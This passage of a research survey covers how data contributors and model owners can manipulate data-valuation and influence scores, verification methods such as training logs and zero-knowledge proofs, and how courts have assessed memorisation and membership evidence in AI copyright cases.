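Zahn and colleagues address this by combining the filter with information about the contributor, such as past reliability and whether anyone has verified the data. In the simulated group, this kept all of the experts' data, 78% of the novices' and none of the attackers'. But they also simulated the reputations and made them a fairly good guide to quality. In another test, where attackers had faked good credentials, the combined method had an error rate of 20.5%, compared with 9.3% for the filter alone. A more cautious version, which ignores reputation when it conflicts with the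 gradients, brought the error rate back to 9.3%.

Reputation protects established contributors who submit something unusual, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. An unknown musician with an original style could lose out both for being unknown and for sounding different. Zahn and colleagues suggest a minimum reputation score for each newcomer's first ten contributions, though this would also give a dishonest newcomer ten chances to cheat. They did not use this rule in their test with novices and experts.

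### Changing what earns money

A payment rule can also make honesty more profitable without treating unusual data as suspicious. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) addresses cheating while the coordinator calculates the scores. Some of the training runs in the paper's Shapley calculation use only part of a participant's data. In joint training the coordinator can't see the data, so it has to trust each participant to use the right part. A participant can raise its score by secretly using all its data in runs where a good result helps it, and spoiling its data in runs where a bad result helps it.

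In tests with three participants, this increased the cheat's Shapley value by 106% to 210% and its Banzhaf value, which discourages copying, by 81% to 348%. Zheng and colleagues' alternative, Truth-Shapley, calculates a participant's total only from runs in which every participant uses either all of its data or none. Under Truth-Shapley, the cheat gained nothing in any of the tests.

Truth-Shapley changes only which runs count, so it doesn't penalise rare data. But it wouldn't stop the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, because a participant who alters its data before the first run and uses the altered version in every run wouldn't be misreporting anything between runs.

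Sellers may also lie about things other than their data. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds that leave-one-out and Shapley payments give people no reason to report private information truthfully. Myerson payments, a rule from auction theory, do give them a reason, but a seller who reports that information truthfully can still be paid for altered data.

Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, come closest to a rule that discourages altering data before training. They value a group's data by how much it improves the model's predictions on a hidden test set:

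$$v(D_C)=\log p(T^*\mid D_C)-\log p(T^*)$$

The first term is the log probability that a model trained on the group's data $D_C$ gives to the hidden test data $T^*$. The second is the same quantity before the model trains on any contributor's data. Each contributor then receives a Shapley value, or a similar average, based on these scores.

A logarithmic score rewards honest predictions. Suppose a hospital believes, based on its records, that 70% of patients recover. If the model predicts 70%, the hospital expects an average score of $0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3=-0.61$ per patient. If the hospital alters its records so that the model predicts 90%, the expected score falls to $0.7\ln 0.9+0.3\ln 0.1=-0.76$. Exaggeration raises the score slightly for each patient who recovers but lowers it much more for each one who doesn't.

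The contributors in Wang and colleagues' experiments didn't know the test examples either, so hiding the test set isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Sim and colleagues' scheme differs because it pays for better predictions, whereas the top-100 rule pays for influence of any kind. Their proof applies to Bayesian models, which calculate probabilities directly from stated assumptions, and it assumes that the other contributors are honest and that nobody uses more than one name. They warn that paying for accuracy, the usual measure, may not have the same effect, because someone can change a model's parameters without changing its most likely answer.

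The tests of the rule used four datasets, including heart disease records and images of blood cells. One of three contributors tried withholding half its data, adding noise to the labels or the inputs, submitting everything three times, and adding mislabelled artificial data. Submitting data honestly earned the most on average in all the main tests. It was no longer the best strategy when the hidden test set contained many errors, because withholding data or adding noise made the model less confident, which reduced its measured error on the faulty answers.

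The rule is also hard to use when dividing a fixed sum of money, as STIM plans to do. If the scheme divides each score by a figure that depends on what contributors submit, the proof no longer holds. Sim and colleagues recommend setting the price per unit of score in advance and capping each payment. In one test, a contributor who submitted all their data three times earned as much as an honest one because both reached the cap.

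Where no independent test set exists, one payment scheme uses part of each contributor's data to test the other contributors' data. A contributor's test data must not affect its own pay, because the contributor could raise that pay by making its test data match the rest of its data. Bad test data can still lower other contributors' pay, as happened when one contributor added mislabelled artificial examples.

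The payment for rare data under this rule depends on what the hidden test set contains. Scans of a rare disease could earn a lot if the test set includes enough patients with that disease, because few other contributors could improve those predictions. If it includes none, the same scans would earn little or nothing, however accurate. Whoever assembles the test set therefore decides which rare data are worth collecting, and publishing the set so that contributors can check it would make cheating easier.

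## When the model owner controls the scores

A contributor who wants a higher score has to change their data or the names they submit it under, but a model owner can change the model instead. Yadav and colleagues study a dishonest owner who secretly works with some of the contributors, chooses a model for the scores it produces, and then computes those scores correctly. Any owner with a stake in a contributor's pay has a motive to choose a model this way, as Warner would if it both owned Sureel and trained a model.

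### Equally accurate models with different scores

Suppose a model classifies animals as cats or rabbits by ear length, and its only parameter is a cutoff. Anna supplied a cat with 5 cm ears and Ben a rabbit with 9 cm ears. No test animal has ears between 6 and 8 cm long, so the model classifies every test animal correctly with any cutoff in that range.

The model also gives a probability for each answer, which gets closer to 50% as the ear length approaches the cutoff. With a standard logistic curve, the size of an example's gradient equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. Examples near the cutoff therefore have larger gradients. In a model with one parameter, each example's estimated effect is proportional to its gradient, so a scheme that paid by the size of the effect would divide the money like this:

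| Cutoff | Gradient for Anna's cat | Gradient for Ben's rabbit | Anna's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 0.27 | 0.05 | 85% | 15% |
| 7 cm | 0.12 | 0.12 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 cm | 0.05 | 0.27 | 15% | 85% |

Honest training would arrive at 7 cm, which gives the lowest average loss. An owner who wanted to favour Anna could use 6 cm without causing any extra mistakes. Models with thousands or billions of parameters offer many more ways to do this.

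### Moving a chosen image to first place

Yadav and colleagues tested the idea on three standard image collections, each with between 3,680 and 50,000 training images. A ready-made neural network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and a linear model learned to classify the images from those numbers. They then picked 50 training images at random from each collection and, for each one, looked for a model that would give it the highest influence score of any training image.

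Their program started with parameters close to the honest model's and adjusted them step by step, raising the chosen image's score and lowering the scores of the images above it. A limit on how far the parameters could move kept the model's accuracy close to the original's.

| Collection | Accuracy of honest model | Images moved to first place, losing at most 3 points of accuracy | Images moved to first place at best | Accuracy lost at best |
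|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

A cruder method, giving the chosen image extra weight during training, never moved an image to first place.

A 3-point loss in accuracy is noticeable if someone has the honest model for comparison. On CIFAR-10, it would raise the error rate from 10.2% to 13.2%. But a buyer normally sees only one model and doesn't know how accurate the honest one would have been.

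The owner also knew which test images would determine the scores. On unfamiliar test images, the chosen image's rank tended to fall, though it was more likely to stay within a longer list of top-scoring images. A hidden test set would therefore give more protection to a scheme that paid only the top few examples than to one that paid the top 300.

Images that started near the top or bottom of the ranking were the easiest to move, because their scores respond most strongly to changes in the parameters. A dishonest owner might therefore do better working with a contributor whose data ranked almost last than with one whose data ranked in the middle.

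### What the owner can't do

Some examples can't reach the top of the ranking whatever the owner does. Yadav and colleagues prove this for logistic regression by constructing a dataset in which one example has a negative score and another a positive score for every possible setting of the parameters. The first therefore always ranks below the second, and if the dataset contains 300 copies of the second, the first can't enter the top 300. The proof doesn't establish how common such examples are, so it gives a contributor little protection against a rival's favoured data. In the experiments, 6% to 15% of the chosen images never reached first place, but the search may have missed a model that would have put them there.

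An auditor could also detect scores that the owner invented at random. For each training example, the influence formula multiplies the test example's gradient by a fixed list of numbers. In the ear-length model, if one test animal has twice the gradient of another, every training example's score for the first must be twice its score for the second. Even without the training data, an auditor who has the model can compute the test gradients, ask the owner for enough scores to work out the fixed numbers, and check whether those numbers predict the scores for new test examples.

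This test needs at least as many test examples as the model has parameters, so it suits a small linear model but not a language model with billions of parameters. It would also not detect it if the owner doubled every one of Anna's scores, because doubled scores keep the right proportions between test examples.

### Altered scores in a fairness correction

Influence scores can also affect people who contributed no data. In one method for making a model fairer, a developer trains a first model, uses influence scores to weight the training examples, and trains a second model on the weighted data. Someone who wanted the second model to be less fair could tamper with the first.

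Yadav and colleagues did this by multiplying all the first model's parameters by the same number. Logistic regression classifies people by whether a weighted sum is positive or negative, so the multiplication doesn't change any classifications. But it changes the probabilities, and therefore the gradients. In the ear-length example with a 6 cm cutoff, making the probability curve twice as steep would raise Anna's share from 85% to 98%.

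They tried this on data about income, reoffending and credit risk. They measured fairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model gave a positive prediction. Tampering changed this gap in the second model by up to 16%, while accuracy stayed similar. Larger multipliers didn't always widen the gap, but a cheat could try several and keep the one that worked best.

Both kinds of tampering can show up in the training loss even when accuracy looks normal. Moving the ear-length cutoff from 7 to 6 cm raises the average loss on Anna's and Ben's animals from 0.127 to 0.181. Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether the model is at a minimum of its loss, though they didn't test this defence. The kind of logistic regression that the influence formula assumes has only one minimum, so the check should leave the owner very little freedom to tamper. An auditor could run the check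 in one pass through the training data. It is much less useful for neural networks, because developers rarely train them to a minimum.

### Choosing after seeing who would be paid

The owner of a neural network may be able to get different scores without tampering, because scores already vary between honest training runs. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found that every influence method it tested was extremely sensitive to the starting parameters, the order of the data and the number of examples processed at each step. *f-INE* (2025) reports inconsistent scores for handwritten digits when the order of just two training images changed. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominated the scores, that most of the noise came from the starting parameters, and that scores were less reliable for larger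 models.

An owner could train a model several times with different seeds (numbers that determine the starting parameters and the data order) and keep the run that gives a friend the highest payment. Suppose the friend's payment averages $1,000 across runs and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $200. The highest payment from ten runs would average about $1,300, and from a hundred runs about $1,500. Checking the chosen model for tampering would find nothing, because the owner would have trained every model honestly.

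Training a large model repeatedly is expensive. But developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training, and an owner could score several of those instead.

The choice of seed probably has less effect on large groups of data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the contributions of whole domains of text followed the same broad pattern under ordinary seed changes. One run of a 410-million-parameter model behaved differently, but its training had failed. A large record company's total may therefore vary less between runs than a single songwriter's payment.

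The scoring rule involves choices that don't affect the final model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, examine a family of rules that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Computing either value requires measuring the performance of models trained on very small groups of data, where the right procedure is often unclear. For instance, ordinary regression with 100 variables has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records. An analyst could reasonably use another kind of regression for those groups or assign them a value of zero.

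Suppose a model is worth $9,000 when trained on data from Anna, Ben and Carla, $6,000 with any two of them, $6,000 with Anna alone, and nothing with Ben or Carla alone. Under the Shapley value, Anna gets $5,000 and the others get $2,000 each. If the analyst decides that one person's data is too little to train a meaningful model, and so sets the value of each person's data alone to zero, all three get $3,000 each, even though the buyer receives the same model.

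Diehl and Wilson show that a search that takes little computation can find which of these options most favours a chosen group. Honest analysts have a different problem, because the theory doesn't determine which option is right.

People can search for convenient explanations of individual decisions in a similar way. *X Hacking* (2024) describes automated searches for an accurate model whose feature attribution supports the explanation the searcher wants. These searches have limits too. On about a third of the datasets, the search ran out of time before finding a more accurate model with a different top-ranked input.

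### Fixing the choices in advance

The easiest remedy is to make the owner choose the training data, seed, settings, checkpoint to score and attribution method before anyone can calculate the payments. The owner would record these choices in a document and publish its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the document. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way for a trainer to commit verifiably to a seed.

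An owner who already has the data could still try a hundred seeds in private and commit to the best one. To prevent this, the rules could require the owner to commit to the data and settings first, then take the seed from a source nobody controls, such as a public lottery draw. The rules would also have to specify when the owner may restart a run. Training sometimes fails, but an owner who decides what counts as failure could keep restarting until the payments suited them.

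Averaging scores over several training runs would reduce the owner's gain from picking one. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how data changes the whole range of outputs that repeated training could produce. In Anna's case, averaging ten runs would cut the standard deviation from $200 to about $63. Computing the average directly would take ten training runs, and the result would partly describe models that no customer ever used.

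Committing to an attribution method in advance prevents the owner from changing it later, but the first choice can still be biased. Different methods give different scores, and an owner who knows from last year's model which one favours large catalogues can openly commit to that one. Contributors could ask for a say in the choice, or for an auditor to run a search like Diehl and Wilson's and report how much each group's payment varies across reasonable options.

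### Recomputing the training

An auditor also has to check that the owner kept to the commitment. This requires checking the training itself, because the scores can be correct for a tampered model.

Retraining the model from scratch costs about as much as the original training. The results may also differ even when everyone is honest, because chips can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) solves the rounding problem by training at higher precision and saving rounding decisions for the auditor to reuse. The method slows training and takes up storage. All parties must also trust the auditor, and the owner must be willing to share the model's weights.

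It is cheaper to replay only a sample of the training. In the system that Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built, software keeps a signed record of every update, including the data used and fingerprints of the model before and after. If an owner altered the model after training and left this out of the record, the final model wouldn't match. If the owner disguised the alteration as $k$ ordinary updates and the auditor replayed a random 1% of all updates, the chance of catching at least one false update would be

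$$1-0.99^k$$

The search that Yadav and colleagues used took 100 steps, which would give a 63% chance of detection. The chance would be over 99% with 500 steps but only 1% with a single large step. Later honest training would tend to undo an alteration, so a cheat would probably make it near the end of training. An auditor could therefore replay the last updates every time, as well as a random sample.

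Liu and Sharma demonstrated their system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main test, which used the largest model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. But the recording software runs on the trainer's own computers, and the practical version depends on the assumption that the trainer can't tamper with it.

### Cryptographic proof

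A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data or the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the owner uses data outside the declared set, skips or reorders updates, or changes the training settings. That would rule out secretly altering the model. But an owner could honestly train a hundred models with different random seeds and produce a valid proof for whichever one made the most money, so the seed would still need to be fixed beforehand.

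Proofs that the scores were computed correctly are already practical for some simple methods. In *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), contributors publish commitments to their data, and the operator of a data marketplace proves that the scores come from that data. Generating a proof took between 6 seconds and 38 minutes for datasets of up to 60,000 examples, and checking one took less than 5 seconds.

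ZK-Value credits a training example when it resembles test examples with the same label. The scores don't depend on the buyer's model, so nobody could change them by choosing a different model. But they don't measure what the buyer's model learned from each example, and the method works only for classification. Practical proofs for influence functions remain an open problem.

Proving that training was honest is much harder. Kaizen, the system introduced in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), takes about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration for an image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). For language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes when only a small set of added parameters changes.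 That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At this rate, proving 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days, which might be acceptable for a valuable licence. Proving pretraining would take much longer, because it has far more steps and changes every parameter.

Liang and colleagues avoid this work by proving only how the finished model performs. The owner commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test data, so the owner cannot tune the model to a known test set. The owner then proves the test result. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. A model altered to favour Anna could still pass, because its performance would be almost unchanged.

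*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more complete approach called ZkAudit. The owner first proves that a particular dataset produced a particular model, and auditors can later request any calculation on that dataset and model. They could ask for influence scores, but the owner would still need to produce the proof of training, which is expensive.

No zero-knowledge system has yet proved the pretraining of a frontier model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that would prove only the steps an auditor selects. The owner would commit to the data, the starting parameters and the architecture, then publish fingerprints of intermediate results during training. Separate devices would record the traffic between the owner's computers to prevent the owner from fabricating a training run.

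Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs put the overhead at a factor of about 500,000. The new figure excludes the cost of generating the proofs. They expect a working prototype to take about three years, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

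## What courts accept as proof that a model copied or caused harm

So far, courts deciding whether AI models copied protected works have relied on much simpler evidence than proof of what the models were trained on. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs after comparing the lyrics with the text ChatGPT wrote when asked for them. The judges did not know exactly what data OpenAI had trained on.

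### Nine lyrics and a simple request

The claimant was GEMA, the German collecting society, which had found the lyrics by prompting ChatGPT. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) gives one example of its prompts, a request to reproduce the chorus of "Atemlos", a recent German hit. ChatGPT sometimes returned the lyrics exactly and sometimes with slight changes. The court found the songs too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, and concluded that the models had memorised them in training.

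OpenAI objected that its models hold patterns learned from the whole dataset, not copies of particular texts, and that ChatGPT only strings together likely words, so its answers vary. The court considered this irrelevant. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, quotes the judgment as holding that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail". The deciding fact was that people could get the lyrics back out, even if they needed software to do it, just as they need a player to hear a song stored on a CD.

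GEMA therefore didn't need an interpretability finding about which parameters held "Atemlos", and OpenAI couldn't defeat the claim by describing the parameters differently.

The simple prompts also helped the court decide who was responsible. It accepted that a user who provokes an infringing answer may be responsible for it, but it didn't count a plain request for a chorus as provocation. A prompt that included most of a lyric would also have been poor evidence, since the model could have copied the words from the prompt.

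European copyright law lets developers copy works to analyse them, unless the owner objects. The court held that this exception for text and data mining didn't cover lyrics memorised in a model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, disclose the revenue from them and pay damages. It also set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the ban. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

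### Keeping the closest of 176 attempts

On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno. This time nobody disputed that Suno had used the six songs at issue for training. It had taken them from YouTube by getting around the site's download protection, as Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains. The parties disagreed about whether the model contained the songs and who was responsible for outputs that resembled them.

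GEMA prompted the model with only a song's title, lyrics and musical style. It repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the outputs that were most strikingly similar to the originals. If a prompt produces a recognisable copy 1% of the time, four attempts have a 4% chance of finding one and 176 attempts have an 83% chance. Repeating the prompt is a fair way to show that the model can reproduce a song, but the closest outputs don't show how often an ordinary user would get a copy, which matters for damages. A claimant could show both by reporting every attempt.

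GEMA supplied the lyrics itself and claimed only for the compositions, so matching lyrics were not evidence that the compositions had been copied. GEMA relied instead on melody, harmony and rhythm, which it says largely matched the originals. Lyrics partly determine a tune's rhythm, so a useful control would be to give the same prompts to a generator whose developer had never used these songs.

Suno argued that GEMA had caused the infringement by using complex prompts designed to produce copies. The court called the prompts simple and open-ended, and attributed the copies to the training data and the model's architecture. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail. The comparison works for a song that people can recover from the model, but it would be misleading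 for the training music as a whole, because people can play any MP3 file, whereas GEMA's evidence concerned six famous songs.

When Simmons & Simmons wrote about the judgment in August, Suno could still appeal.

### Why London and California reached different results

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that the photo agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The judge accepted expert evidence that the model learns statistical patterns and could not store its whole training set, because the images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights only 3.44 gigabytes.

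The weights are about 64,000 times smaller than the dataset, so they can't store all of it, but they could store some. At 100 kilobytes per compressed image, the 3.44 gigabytes of weights could hold about 34,000 pictures. The judge accepted that memorisation can happen, for instance with watermarks that appear in many images, but found no evidence that the model had memorised any of the copyrighted works in the case.

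The Freelance says the Munich court directly contradicted the London one. Taylor Wessing sees less of a conflict and thinks the difference in evidence was decisive, and its view is more convincing. GEMA had lyrics from the model to compare with the originals, and Getty had no similar evidence. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal from November 10, 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty is asking the court to hold Stability AI liable for infringing Getty's copyright in the UK.

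In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in California in June 2025, a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Their expert used prompts designed to make the models reproduce the books, but got no more than fifty words and punctuation marks from any model. The judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books. This counted in Meta's favour under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, because a model that can't reproduce a book is less likely to replace it in the market. The judge didn't decide whether the models' weights were a copy.

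Meta had also given its models further training to stop them from outputting memorised text, so a defendant can affect how much an expert can extract. In California that was a reasonable result, since suppressing quotations also reduces the harm the court was assessing. Under the Munich approach, lyrics inside the model infringe copyright even if nobody asks for them, so the same training might hide an infringement without ending it. A court that takes this approach could let the claimant's expert test a version of the model from before that training.

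Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, think American courts applying current law will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley once represented Meta in *Kadrey*.) One difficulty is that what counts as straightforward depends on the state of the art, so a better prompting technique could lead a court to find a copy in a model that nobody had changed.

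Proof that a developer used a work may not be enough to win. Sag explains in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that a federal judge in New York is considering whether training language models on copyrighted books and news articles is fair use. If it is, a claimant who can prove only that training took place would lose, but might still have a case if they could extract the work from the model.

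### Answers that come from a search

A close match between an article and a chatbot's answer isn't always evidence that the chatbot's model was trained on the article. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google, claiming that it had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and reproduced them in answers. The Hungarian court hearing the case referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who proposes a solution to the judges, advised them not to answer the questions about training.

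According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), one of Advocate General Szpunar's reasons was that no evidence showed Google had trained the models on Like Company's articles. Gemini can search the web while it answers, so it may repeat an article it has just retrieved. Szpunar presumes that Gemini used the articles this way (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Anyone testing for memorisation therefore has to turn off web search first.

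Copying is easier to prove when a chatbot finds an article through a search, because a judge can read both the article and the answer. Szpunar proposes that the ruling should depend partly on how the chatbot obtained the article, for example by getting around a paywall. It should also depend on whether the answer reports only facts, which anyone may use, or repeats the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original.

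Szpunar also takes the provisional view that the exception for text and data mining generally allows training. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had only begun their deliberations. The Munich court had expected this case to clarify the exception, but if the judges agree that the questions about training are hypothetical, OpenAI's appeal may go ahead without a binding answer.

### The rate of false accusations

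Models don't reproduce most of the works they were trained on when prompted for them. Membership inference looks for weaker signs that a work was in the training data, such as a language model assigning the text an unusually high probability. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this can't be convincing evidence for large commercial models, because nobody can determine how often the test would give a false positive.

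They define that rate as

$$\text{FPR}=\Pr\bigl[\,T(f,x)\in S\;\big|\;f\text{ trained without }x\,\bigr]$$

Here $T(f,x)$ is the test result for model $f$ and work $x$, and $S$ is the range of results that leads to an accusation. The probability is over the models the developer might have produced without the work. Estimating it directly requires training some of those models, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and usually couldn't afford the computation.

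Researchers have tried to avoid this by running the test on texts the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues show how that can fail. The test could wrongly flag one book as training data for half of all models trained without it, but never flag any other unseen book. Testing only the other books would then suggest a false accusation rate of zero, even though the rate for this book is one in two.

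Finding comparable texts is also difficult. Articles published after the developer stopped collecting data mention later events, so they differ from older articles whether or not the model was trained on the older ones. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem. But the developer may have copied the newspaper's website a year earlier, in which case the model was trained on neither set.

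An author could instead test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published book than to unpublished drafts, but a model might do so without having trained on the book. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the novels would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model can learn enough for a summary from a book's Wikipedia page.

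### Planted strings, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. With planted strings, a publisher might hide a randomly chosen nine-digit number in the code of each web page. Later it compares the probability that the model assigns to the real number with the probabilities for the alternatives. If there are $|\mathcal X|$ possible numbers and the real one is among the $k$ most probable, then

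$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}$$

If the number ranks in the top 1%, the false accusation rate is at most 1%, and if it ranks first among a billion, the rate is at most one in a billion. The test doesn't require retraining the model, because a number that wasn't in the training data is no more likely than the others to rank highly.

The argument fails if the publisher didn't choose the number at random, or if other people repeat the number. A publisher could record a cryptographic hash of the number in advance to show that it didn't pick a convenient one afterwards. A developer could also strip out hidden code and train on the visible article, which would remove the evidence that it had used the article.

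Watermarking software alters the visible text. It secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words) and uses the green ones slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text will tend to do the same. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens where ordinary writing would have about 9, and the probability of this happening by chance is $7\times10^{-14}$. They report that researchers could detect training on watermarked text when it made up as little as 5% of the training data. A single newspaper could not supply anywhere near that share of a large language model's training data, and few novelists would accept software influencing their choice of words.

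Extraction, the method GEMA used, needs no preparation. The risk that a match is accidental is roughly

$$\text{FPR}\lesssim\frac{|\mathcal P|}{|\mathcal U|}$$

where $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of prompts tried and $|\mathcal U|$ is the number of plausible outputs. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because almost no other continuation is plausible. A model that continues the opening of a newspaper report word for word for several sentences provides strong evidence, because the report could have gone on in countless ways.

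The formula assumes that all plausible outputs are about equally likely, which isn't true of pop music. If we apply it to 176 attempts anyway, the chance of an accidental match is at most 0.02% if there are a million plausible tunes, and at most 18% if there are a thousand. A match to a whole melody is therefore much better evidence of copying than a match to a four-bar hook.

### Measurements on OLMo 2

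*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested how well membership inference would work if the missing model, a version not trained on the documents in question, did exist. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, because the Allen Institute for AI, which developed it, publishes the training data and the exact order in which it was used. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They randomly chose one document from each pair, then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's initial training with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's original model served as the version that hadn't been trained on them.

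Inserting a previously unseen document a single time raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. But the gains varied so much between documents that few individual cases were clear. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the main test identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Tests that didn't use the comparison model identified at most 1.6%.

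The meaning of a positive result also depends on how many of the tested documents were in the training data to begin with:

| Tested documents that were in training | Flagged documents that were in training |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% |

Even if a test wrongly flags only one in a hundred articles the model wasn't trained on, a publisher that runs its whole archive through the test and sues over the flagged articles could be wrong about most of them.

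Setting a separate threshold for each type of document and adjusting for random variation between tokens helped with some kinds of text and raised the overall detection rate to 31.4%. Short StackExchange posts were much easier to identify than scientific papers. Repetition made a larger difference. The main method identified 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each of those groups had only about 100 pairs.

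Famous works appear on many websites, so their owners are more likely to find evidence that a model was trained on them. GEMA's cases concerned hits such as "Atemlos", "Rasputin" and "Mambo No. 5". A little-known songwriter could have an equally good legal claim but be unable to prove it from the model.

Groups of documents gave much clearer results than single ones. With 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5% false positive rate would detect real training 80% of the time. Reaching that detection rate took 14 pairs when the comparison model had seen the same data in a different order, and 87 when the only comparison was an earlier checkpoint. A 5% false positive rate is still high for an accusation, because a collecting society that tested 20 innocent developers would wrongly accuse one on average.

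The texts used for comparison also have to resemble the texts being tested. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data with unseen StackExchange posts, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had trained on many other scientific papers, so it assigned higher probability to all such papers. A newspaper might similarly mistake training on a rival's articles for training on its own.

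A publisher could prepare for a group test by writing articles in pairs and publishing one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. It would lose the income from the unpublished articles, and other sites might quote the published ones. Comparing the model with the developer's records is usually better. A court can find out directly whether an article was in the training data by ordering the developer to search for it, and in the Suno case an admission made it unnecessary to test for this at all.

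Ordinary post-training wouldn't necessarily destroy the statistical evidence. After Banaei and colleagues applied the institute's full recipe for turning the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. However, they tested only one small model, and the recipe wasn't designed to hide training data.

### Putting a price on one work

A court that finds infringement must then decide what the developer owes. DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) reports that Suno must disclose its revenues and pay damages, but the court hasn't set a sum. Simmons & Simmons note that damages may be hard to quantify because the extent of the infringement and the harm is unclear.

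Revenue figures alone won't solve this, because most subscribers pay a flat fee for everything a service can do, and no part of the fee is assigned to "Rasputin". Under the US Copyright Act, a copyright owner who claims an infringer's profits has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer then has to prove its costs and show which profits came from something other than the copied work. An AI developer could point to its engineers, its computers and millions of other works.

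A developer might also offer influence scores to show that a book contributed almost nothing, and the scores could be correct. Suppose a model makes $200 million a year in profit, and its developer copied 100,000 novels without permission to train it. Removing any one novel wouldn't change the profit, but removing them all would cut it by $50 million. If a court based damages on leave-one-out effects, an author who sued alone would get nothing. If all the authors sued together and the $50 million were divided equally among the books, they would get $500 per novel. A court can't determine from influence scores which of these comparisons the law should use.

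The largest settlement over AI and books did not require measuring each book's influence on a model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement allots the same amount to each of about 482,000 books, roughly $3,000 before legal fees. By default, the author and publisher of a trade book each take half.

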